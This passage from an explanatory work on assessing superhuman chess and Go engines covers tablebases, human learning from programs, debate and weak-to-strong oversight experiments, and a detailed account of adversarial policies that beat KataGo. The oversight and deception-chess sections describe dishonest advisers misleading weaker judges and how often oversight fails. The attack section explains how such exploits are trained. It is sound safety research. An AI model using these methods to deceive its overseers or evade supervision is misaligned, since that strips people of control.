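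An evaluation is more credible if it stays the same as the search grows. On the 7×7 board, the first five to seven moves of the opening book's main lines hardly changed even as the book grew fiftyfold. A stable evaluation can still be wrong, however, because on 8×8 some lines that KataGo gave a 50% win rate after millions of visits turned out to be losses.

The main obstacle to judging one 9×9 opening was KataGo's neural network. The opening is a first move on the 3–4 point, three lines from one edge and four from the other. Older networks rated it poorly, but deep analysis rated it playable, and an earlier opening book found no refutation in hundreds of millions of visits. In mid-2023 the project spent about three months retraining a network specifically for 9×9. According to KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, the new network suggested a different reply for White, after which the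 opening seems to lose. The developer is far from certain of this, and wrote in *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!* that a later analysis might reverse the verdict again.

### Why engines can agree and be wrong

A second engine is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two engines each misjudge 2% of positions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of positions, and their agreement is strong evidence. If the second engine is wrong in half the positions where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 1% of positions. If they misjudge exactly the same positions, checking with the second engine doesn't help.

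Engines often have a lot in common. Many Go programs learn by self-play with similar networks, and several share the blind spot that the cyclic attack exploits. In chess, Stockfish and Leela are less independent than their different search methods suggest. The Stockfish team says that its current training process can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. If Leela consistently misjudges some kind of position, Stockfish's network may learn the same error.

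Independent work is therefore valuable even from a weaker program. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, trained a separate 9×9 network and used it to build a book, with 400,000 simulated continuations per position (*Crazy Stone is playing on CGOS 9x9*, 2020). KataGo's book agrees with many of its main lines but differs in many places. If two books give different results for the same position under the same rules, at least one is wrong.

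More search does not always remove an error, because a policy network guides Leela's search. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a puzzle with a forced checkmate and let it examine 60 million positions. Leela did not find the mate, and 92.5% of those positions followed from a single wrong capture. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position from a game against Stockfish where Leela missed a forced mate in five moves after searching more than a million positions. Alpha–beta search, the method Stockfish uses, would typically find such a mate almost at once, because it does not depend on a policy network to select which moves to examine. A different search method can therefore expose errors even if the two engines evaluate positions alike.

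Deeper search of either kind long failed to help with *fortresses* in chess. In a fortress, one side is well behind in material but the other side cannot break through, so the game is a draw. In a simple example, White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and the black king is in the corner where the pawn needs to promote. If the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, White can never drive the king out. Engines have special knowledge of this endgame, but they have long misjudged more complicated fortresses.

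The stronger side in a fortress can keep moving its pieces back and forth without losing anything. A search that looks 30 or 40 moves ahead therefore finds the same extra material at the end of every line and shows the same large advantage. The fifty-move rule makes the game a draw only after each player has made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is usually further than the search reaches. A second engine that values the extra material in a similar way will make the same error. A person can sometimes see the draw without calculating that far, by checking that the attacker has no way in.

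Stockfish 18, released in 2026, adjusts its evaluations based on patterns it finds during the search. Its developers say that this and other changes let it detect stalemates and evaluate fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but they gave no figures for fortresses. The overall gain over Stockfish 17 was up to 46 Elo points, but that is an average over ordinary games, so it is little evidence of how much the engine improved at stalemates and fortresses.

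### Endgame tablebases

An *endgame tablebase* gives the exact result under perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it backwards, starting with every position in which one side has been mated. It then finds the positions from which a player can force one of these, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining positions are draws. A move was a mistake if the tablebase shows a worse result for the player who made it after the move than before.

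Endgame tablebases show for certain whether a move is correct. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) contrasts them with ordinary engines, which play well in any position but mostly cannot offer that guarantee. It also reports that even the world's best players make errors at a non-trivial rate in positions with few pieces. Tablebases cover only such positions, while a game starts with 32 pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for all positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, and *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof) announced that anyone could consult it on the chess site Lichess. Work on eight pieces was still under way in 2024.

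Haque and colleagues used tablebases to measure how close Leela comes to perfect play. They collected every unique legal position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, and kept the more than 20 million where the player to move could spoil a win or a draw. For each position, they recorded the move Leela chose using its policy network alone and the move it chose after a search. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

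Without search, Leela's network made 47,586 mistakes, all but five of them with four pieces on the board. A search of 400 visits reduced the total to 714. In the hardest of these endgames, with a king and a pawn on each side, the network erred in 20,884 of 4.7 million positions without search and in 423 with it.

Haque's 2021 thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection*, added a five-piece endgame in which a king, queen and rook face a king and queen. This endgame has more than 100 million legal positions, so Haque tested a random 1% sample.

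| Visits per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

Haque concluded that performance gets worse as pieces are added. The table probably exaggerates this, because the five-piece column contains only one endgame, which Haque chose partly for its difficult positions. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, tested a newer Leela on seven endgames with four pieces and six with five. Their combined counts show that the network alone erred in 0.9% of the four-piece positions and 1.7% of the five-piece ones, which is roughly double, whereas Haque's figures show an eightfold increase. Neither result supports extrapolating to a middlegame with 25 pieces.

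Sadmine and colleagues also found that the networks of Leela and Stockfish 15.1 have different weaknesses. When each side had a king and a rook, Stockfish's network spoiled 1.63% of the winning positions and Leela's 0.23%. With a king, queen and rook against a king and a pawn, Leela's network did worse, spoiling 1.14% to Stockfish's 0.26%. Comparing the two engines would therefore catch some errors that neither would catch alone.

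These rates count every legal position equally, including many that no sensible game would produce, so they don't show how often Leela makes mistakes in actual play. The definition of a mistake is also lenient, because an engine could score perfectly by moving aimlessly from one winning position to another without ever winning.

A deeper search can lead to a worse choice of move. In one of Haque's five-piece positions, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 visits. From 37 visits to about 80,000 it preferred moves that only draw, and then it returned to a winning one. Anyone who trusted the search at 50,000 visits over the one at 30 would have been wrong. Without search, Leela's policy network made more errors in the kinds of position that are rare in the tables. This suggests that it had too few examples to learn from, but Haque did not count how often such positions occurred in Leela's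 training games.

### Exact answers in Go

Go has no equivalent of these tablebases. In chess, captures reduce the number of pieces until the position is simple enough to look up, while in Go the board fills up with stones. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) lists the exceptions, which include very small boards such as 5×5 and endgames with a special mathematical structure.

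In those endgames, safe stones divide the unfinished parts of the board into areas that cannot affect one another. An exact solver analyses each area separately and calculates how much each move would gain. A move that gains at least as much as every other is correct. If the gains cannot be ranked, the solver searches the leading candidates. It can solve puzzles that last more than 60 moves because it never has to search all the areas together.

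Husna tested KataGo on 22 such puzzles by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. With a strong network and 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move in about 16 of the 22 on average. In an easier set of positions, taken from perfectly played endings, it found one 98% of the time. But keeping a half-point win requires a correct move every turn, and when KataGo played such positions out against the solver, it held the win in only 90.8% of games.

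More search did not reliably help. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell as visits increased from 100 to 102,400. In one puzzle, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits, and it put White's winning chances below 40% when the true figure was 100%. The program has particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, and it tends to prefer a simple capture to a move worth slightly more.

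Berlekamp and Wolfe composed these puzzles to be difficult, so KataGo surely fails less often in ordinary endgames. The puzzles still matter for judging superhuman play because Berlekamp and Wolfe worked out the correct answers by hand. Even the best human players are weaker than KataGo in ordinary games, but people with the right theory could prove that some of its moves were wrong.

### What each method can certify

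Game results measure a player's overall strength. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol shows that it was probably the stronger player, but is little evidence of whether move 37 was the best move available. Checking a move with a stronger engine shows only whether that engine would choose the same move. Komodo, a much stronger engine than Deep Blue, would also have brought Deep Blue's knight back towards the centre in game 4, but an even stronger engine might choose a different move.

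Only an exact solution can prove a move correct. It can come from a tablebase, a solver, or a forced win short enough for someone to check every defence. Where none of these is available, a consistency check can show that an engine's answers contradict each other, but not that any of them is right. None of the famous moves discussed earlier is in a completed tablebase. Deep Blue's rook move came closest, but the two kings, three rooks, one bishop and two advanced pawns already make eight pieces, and completed tablebases cover at most seven.

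## Teaching and advising judges weaker than the player

Exact solutions cover very few positions, so in most disputes a person who plays worse than the program has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have tried to improve these people's judgment with lessons, explanations and advisers who argue with each other. Most of these experiments measure whether the judge comes to agree with the program, which is easier to test than whether the judge could catch its mistakes.

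### What Go professionals learned from programs

Professionals mostly play one another, so their results cannot show whether they have improved as a group. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, therefore had KataGo mark more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because players seem to learn from programs mainly in that part. In each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the winning chances after that move and after the professional's. The professional's move then received this score:

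quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

If KataGo gives its own choice a 52% chance of winning and the professional's choice 49%, the professional's move scores 97%.

The scores changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the *novel* move in each game, the first one to produce a sequence that no earlier game in their records contained. They estimated that novel moves gained about 1.1 percentage points and other moves about 0.6, after allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Novel moves had scored 0.61 points below the others, but this gap shrank to 0.09.

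Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains of 0.6 points per move add up, a professional now gives away about 18 fewer points by move 60, by KataGo's estimates.

Professionals seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves showed a similar rise in quality. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

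The study compares professionals' play before and after 2016 but has no comparison group that did without programs, so it cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. The scorer, KataGo, is also a Go program, so professionals' scores would rise if they copied a misjudgement that KataGo shares with the programs they study. KataGo is so much stronger than any professional that most of the gain is probably real, but nobody has confirmed this with a scorer that learned differently.

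The timing is less clear than Shin and colleagues' graph suggests. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured what they call tension, which is high when many unsettled groups and areas depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several of them. They calculated it from KataGo's predictions of who would own each point at the end, and from how those predictions changed when they added a stone at random. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled well above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with the first programs to use tree search with random playouts, such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were still far weaker than professionals in 2008, so part of the change probably had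 other causes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go professionals worked out for themselves what to learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess ideas inside AlphaZero's network and teach those ideas to people directly.

Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compare these numbers along two lines of play from the same position, one that AlphaZero's search chose and one that it rejected. They look for a list of weights, v, whose weighted total is higher along the chosen line:

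v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the layer's numbers after t moves along the chosen and rejected lines. Of all the weightings that satisfy the condition, the researchers take the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (3, 5, 1) along the chosen line and (3, 2, 1) along the rejected one. The method would put all the weight on the second number, the only one that differs. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero valued almost equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

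They call each such weighting a *concept*. To find advanced concepts, they focused mainly on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves.

Many of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers next tested whether another program could learn from them. For each concept, they collected positions where the same weighting separated the chosen line from the rejected ones, and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on the first set and tested it on the second. Another copy of the student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

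The researchers also wanted concepts that were absent from human play. They fed grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of all candidates. The concepts that passed are unusual in recorded games, but some player may still have had the same idea.

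Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then took part in the experiment. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

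| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6% for the fourth player, which would be consistent with a score of 7 out of 16. The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

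In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and without that pawn move White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions of the concept may not capture it.

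The sample is small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, at least 8 of 10 changes would be upward about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the variation between concepts alone would make it at least 0.3, given these counts. The gain is still more than twice 0.3, but it is much less certain than it would be with an error of 0.12.

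The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a bigger problem. The student program had a counterpart trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in random positions. The players may therefore have learned the particular concepts, or only that the answers in this experiment tend to be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that world-class players already look for unobvious moves. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and a group that took both tests without a lesson would have shown how much scores change anyway.

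### Explanations in words

Most players will never get puzzles built from a network's internal numbers. They would like the program, or a language model reading its analysis, to explain in words why one move is better than another. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested how good such explanations are.

They asked language models for features of the position that appear after the better move but not after the worse one. The models wrote each feature as a short piece of code, so a computer could check it on positions the models had not seen. Stockfish 18 supplied three groups of eight positions from several moves further on. The first group followed the better move and kept its advantage, the second followed the worse move, and the third contained near misses, which began with the better move but lost the advantage through a later error. A feature's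 score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

The near misses showed that many explanations were empty. In one case, the feature “Black has a pawn on d6” separated the positions after the better move from those after the worse one. But the pawn was also on d6 in a near miss, where the advantage was gone, so it did not explain the advantage.

Eight language models, prompted directly, averaged between 0.03 and 0.17 over 100 positions from master games. Press and Golubev then had each model first collect features that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and choose its explanations from that collection, which raised the averages to between 0.17 and 0.30. But the scoring is harsh. Tossing a coin for every position would average about 0.35, because it would rarely do very badly on any of the three groups, whereas real features often hold in a whole group of similar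 positions, so an irrelevant one tends to be wrong on all eight near misses and score zero.

Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred those from the new method in 60% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so there may be no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The players chose the higher-scoring explanation 61% of the time, and 78% of the time on questions where all the judges agreed. It seems that even titled players are often persuaded by an explanation that fails in a similar position.

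A high score also would not prove that an explanation gives the engine's real reason. Press and Golubev say they measure how well a feature distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning.

### Advisers who may be lying

In the summer of 2023, researchers at chess tournaments in Lebanon paid players to estimate how large an advantage a position gave, and offered them expert advice. Many players stuck to their first estimate. The advice did not significantly narrow the gap between strong and weak players, and the weaker players lost the most by ignoring it.

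A judge cannot simply trust every adviser if some may be dishonest. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a human judge. The judge does not need to be able to find the answer alone, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors.

A chess position shows why this could work. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether White can force a win in ten half-moves. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible lines. The debater who claims a win plays White's moves, and the other plays Black's. The judge follows only the line they play and looks at the final position, which shows who was right if both debaters play perfectly. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* summarises the general result that debate lets a judge who can do only a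 reasonable amount of calculation supervise every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an impossibly long time.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a dishonest one may construct an argument so complicated that the honest one cannot find the flaw without much more computing power. The judge must also be able to assess the position where the debate ends. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but if the debate ends in a quiet middlegame position, the judge can evaluate it no better than the original one.

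A few volunteers tested something similar with human advisers, in a game they called *deception chess*. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three people who are better than both. One adviser is honest and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which.

In the first game, the player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the opponent, a weakened version of the program Komodo, an estimated 1,200 to 1,300. For a 400-point gap, the Elo formula gives the player an expected score of 9% without help. The player won, but afterwards put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain trust. At one point the honest adviser recommended a queen move that would have been a mistake, and a liar argued against it. Later the honest adviser suggested a pawn advance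 that he thought would lead to a simple win, and the others rejected it as too suspicious.

The second player was new to chess and sometimes misread the notation, while the advisers were rated about 1,900. The player's queen was under attack when one of the liars recommended using a knight to take a rook in the corner. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but time was running out. The player took the rook, lost the queen on the next move and was soon checkmated. The player had been sure this adviser was lying, but had not realised there were two liars.

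Two games cannot show how often honest advice wins, and the second player's trouble with notation makes the comparison between them even less informative. The discussions suggest why a larger skill gap might favour the liars. The second player could not follow lines of more than a move or two, so the advisers argued about general principles, which can support a bad move as easily as a good one. A debate judge needs to follow specific moves to see who is wrong.

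Larger experiments on other subjects have compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several studies with human and AI judges, in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate. Many of the human judges' errors in consultancy arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

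More recently, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate was better than consultancy only for judges above a certain level of ability. In one of the successful pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the debater and Opus 4.5, an only slightly older model, was the judge.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and AI models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people, especially those who had been less confident. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). A protocol that works for human judges may not work for AI judges, and vice versa.

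### Weak teachers and strong students

A weaker judge can also supervise a stronger system by labeling examples for it to learn from. Ideally, the system learns what the judge intended without copying the judge's mistakes. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this by training large language models on labels from small ones, with chess puzzles as one of the tasks.

The small model first trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. It then gave its own answers, some of them wrong, to another 50,000, and the large model trained on those. The researchers tested the result on 5,000 further puzzles and measured the *performance gap recovered*:

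PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the large model's score when trained on correct answers. If the teacher solves 40% of the puzzles, the student solves 50% and the ceiling is 80%, then the student recovers 10 of the 40 points between teacher and ceiling, for a PGR of 25%. A student that only imitates the teacher has a PGR of zero.

On chess puzzles, the student recovered much of the gap when it was only a little stronger than its teacher. As the student got larger and the teacher stayed the same, the share of the gap it recovered fell. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports the same pattern in chess, but says that on language tasks the share generally grew with the student and often exceeded 50% for the largest students. The chess result is discouraging for supervising systems far beyond human level, because the method did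 worst where the gap was widest.

One explanation is that a larger student is better at learning the teacher's errors along with its correct answers. The OpenAI team found signs of this overfitting. The large models had also seen chess games in their original training, so the weak teacher was partly bringing out ability they already had. The team got better results on chess by dividing the gap between teacher and student into steps, with each model teaching a slightly stronger one.

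Later work tries to improve the teacher's marks. *Trust Functions* (2026) has the system learn when to trust a weak teacher, and tests this partly on chess puzzles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets the weak judge hear from a critic before marking a stronger model's answer. In the puzzle experiments, a move counts as correct if it matches the known best move, so the researchers can tell whether the student has surpassed its teacher. If a move were disputed and no solver could settle it, they could not calculate the ceiling or the performance gap recovered (PGR).

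### Oversight across a widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and give each side an Elo rating. A model's rating stays flat while its general ability is too low to do the task at all, rises in a straight line as that ability improves, and flattens again when the task is too easy for further ability to help.

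Engels and colleagues applied this to four games between language models and considered chains in which each trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the hidden-role game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in computer code and 9.4% in a wargame. These rates all fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

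In three of the four games, the overseer did little better than a chess player rated 400 points below their opponent. The comparison is rough because general ability and chess strength are measured on different scales. The overseer did much better with debate, but still failed in almost half the cases.

### How much of the gap teaching can close

The Go record is the best evidence that people can learn a good part of what makes a program strong. Professionals improved in positions that were new to them, although nobody had translated the programs' networks into principles. The grandmasters' results support the same conclusion. If the rest of the programs' knowledge is similar, better lessons and more time should continue to narrow the gap between people and programs.

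These successes may instead come from the part of the programs' knowledge that suits human learners. Professionals could choose which of a program's ideas to adopt. Schut and colleagues tested people only on concepts that a weaker program had already learned from examples. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a chess network of grandmaster strength. They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's strength. People might still learn what the deeper layers represent, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's concepts, but existing chess vocabulary would be of limited help.

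Part of the programs' advantage is also calculation, which lessons can do little about. Leela had to examine about 2,200 positions before its search showed why pushing a pawn was right in the endgame described earlier, and no grandmaster can do that at the board. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced games, human error rates climb through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals now play more complicated positions than their predecessors, but they have not learned to handle them as a program does.

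Teaching has narrowed the gap in play but is unlikely to close it. These experiments don't show whether it has made anyone better at catching a superhuman program's mistakes. Both Shin and colleagues and Schut and colleagues gave credit for agreeing with a program, so a player who had absorbed one of its misconceptions would have scored higher for it. A better test would be to mix lines refuted by a tablebase or solver into the lessons and count how many the players reject.

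## Training an opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

Lessons and advisers help people follow a superhuman program's play, but somebody still has to recognise its mistakes. Another approach is to train a second program solely to beat the first. The final score shows whether this worked, so nobody needs to understand the moves. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo. They call KataGo the *victim*, the program trained to beat it the *adversary*, and the adversary's way of playing an *adversarial policy*. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and it wins because KataGo makes blunders that a beginner might avoid.

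### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write exploitability as a formula. For a player π, it is

exploitability(π) = v* − min v(π, o), taking the minimum over all opponents o

Here v(π, o) is π's average score against opponent o, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The *value of the game*, v*, is the average score that perfect play guarantees. The *best response* to π is the opponent against which π has the lowest average score.

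Without draws, the same colour always wins in Go under perfect play, so v* is 0.5 if each player takes Black in half the games. Exploitability then ranges from 0 for a perfect player to 0.5 for a player that some opponent beats every time. Wang and colleagues' best adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo's average score was therefore 0.027, which is 0.473 below v*, so its exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.473.

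Exploitability alone is a crude measure. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning line. Wang and colleagues likewise tracked how much computation their attacks used, along with win rates, because otherwise they could have "attacked" KataGo by training a better Go program for longer or letting it search more deeply.

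The researchers also looked for evidence that the adversary had found a specific weakness, in the form of *non-transitivity*, a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. There were reasons to doubt that such a cycle existed at KataGo's level. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable player, and real self-play should at least remove weaknesses that are easy to find. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

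### What the attacker needs

Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo can show its network a position and read off the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning. Wang and colleagues used only this access, which they call *gray-box access*. They did not use the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. They also assumed that KataGo would stay fixed during the attack, as a downloaded program does. An attacker would have the same access to a commercial program that runs on the attacker's own computer.

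Earlier work had given attackers more power. Lan and colleagues added two carefully chosen moves to the board and found that KataGo then played badly if it examined fewer than 50 positions per move. Like any real opponent, Wang and colleagues' adversary could not choose KataGo's moves, so it had to reach every position through normal play.

### How the adversary learns

The adversary trains much as AlphaZero did, but it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary's network learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

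The adversary also uses a modified tree search. It follows the normal rule on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it picks a reply at random according to KataGo's policy network instead of its own. Suppose a trap wins unless the opponent finds one defensive move, and KataGo's policy network gives that move a probability of 5%. A search that assumes the best reply would rate the trap as worthless, while the adversary's search would give it a 95% chance of success.

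This method predicts how KataGo plays without search, so it underestimates KataGo when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search every time it needs a reply. If the adversary used 600 visits and KataGo 4,096, one move by the adversary could take 600 × 4,096 visits, or about 2.5 million. To save computation, Wang and colleagues trained with the first version.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's would have required more than gray-box access, and starting fresh also encourages the adversary to explore unusual play. But a random player loses every game against KataGo, and it can't learn from results that are all the same. The adversary can still learn something from a lost game because its network, like KataGo's, also learns to predict details such as who will own each point at the end. It also trains against a *curriculum* of increasingly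 strong victims. KataGo's developers publish the networks from its entire training history, so the adversary could begin against an early, weak one and move to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold.

The curriculum for the attack that eventually succeeded against superhuman play had 28 stages. The first eleven used successive KataGo networks without search, ending with the strongest one available. The rest used that network and increased its search from 2 visits to 131,072. The threshold for advancing was a 50% win rate at first and 75% later. The adversary's own network remained small throughout, and evaluating a position with it takes about one forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's network needs.

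### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves some scattered stones in KataGo's area that a human would call dead. The adversary then passes, and if KataGo passes too, the game ends. The computer rules in these matches remove a scattered stone only if the groups around it would survive any number of enemy moves in a row. KataGo's groups were usually not yet that secure, so the stones stayed. Empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player, so KataGo got no points for most of its territory, while the adversary got its whole corner.

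In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 134 points on average. KataGo was actually one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

Some Go players objected that this exploits a scoring rule and has nothing to do with Go. KataGo would win easily under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, along with others, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that this rule set made up between a few percent and perhaps 20% of the training data. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass in a more human way. A neural network can also judge these positions correctly. The adversary's network, which is much smaller than KataGo's,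 predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games in the sample, and it won 98.8%.

The reply shows that KataGo made a real error, but the attack has a more serious limitation in that it works only when KataGo searches very little. When KataGo used 8 visits a move, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it used the more accurate prediction of KataGo's replies. From 32 visits onwards, the adversary could not win. Without search, KataGo can also lose to much cruder tricks. Playing random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of games for White, mostly because of the extra points White receives. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to random legal moves. None of these tricks worked well once the program used as few as 4 visits.

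The pass attack is also easy to block. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has any useful move left, and the adversary then lost all its next 1,000 games. But the rule created a new weakness. In some stand-offs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. The patched KataGo has to move, and another adversary learned to set up such positions. That adversary could beat only the patched version.

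### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. An expert who studied sample games from different stages found no clear strategy in the early ones. About 40% of the way through, the adversary was getting KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties, then capturing it. This worked only when KataGo played without search. About halfway through, the adversary settled on targeting groups that form a ring. Towards the end, it learned to hide the danger further in advance and began to beat KataGo even when KataGo searched thousands of positions.

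The finished adversary also beats the ordinary, unpatched KataGo, so it doesn't depend on the rule about passing. It used 600 visits a move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | Above 99.6% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

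Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes stronger than the best human players at roughly 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it searches more than 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary and can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Training this adversary took about 2,200 V100 days, or 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but fewer than 2% as many games. The games took so much computing power because KataGo searched heavily in the later ones. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attack therefore takes much less computing power than training a new KataGo, but far more than a home computer could provide in a weekend.

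### One game from the bait to the capture

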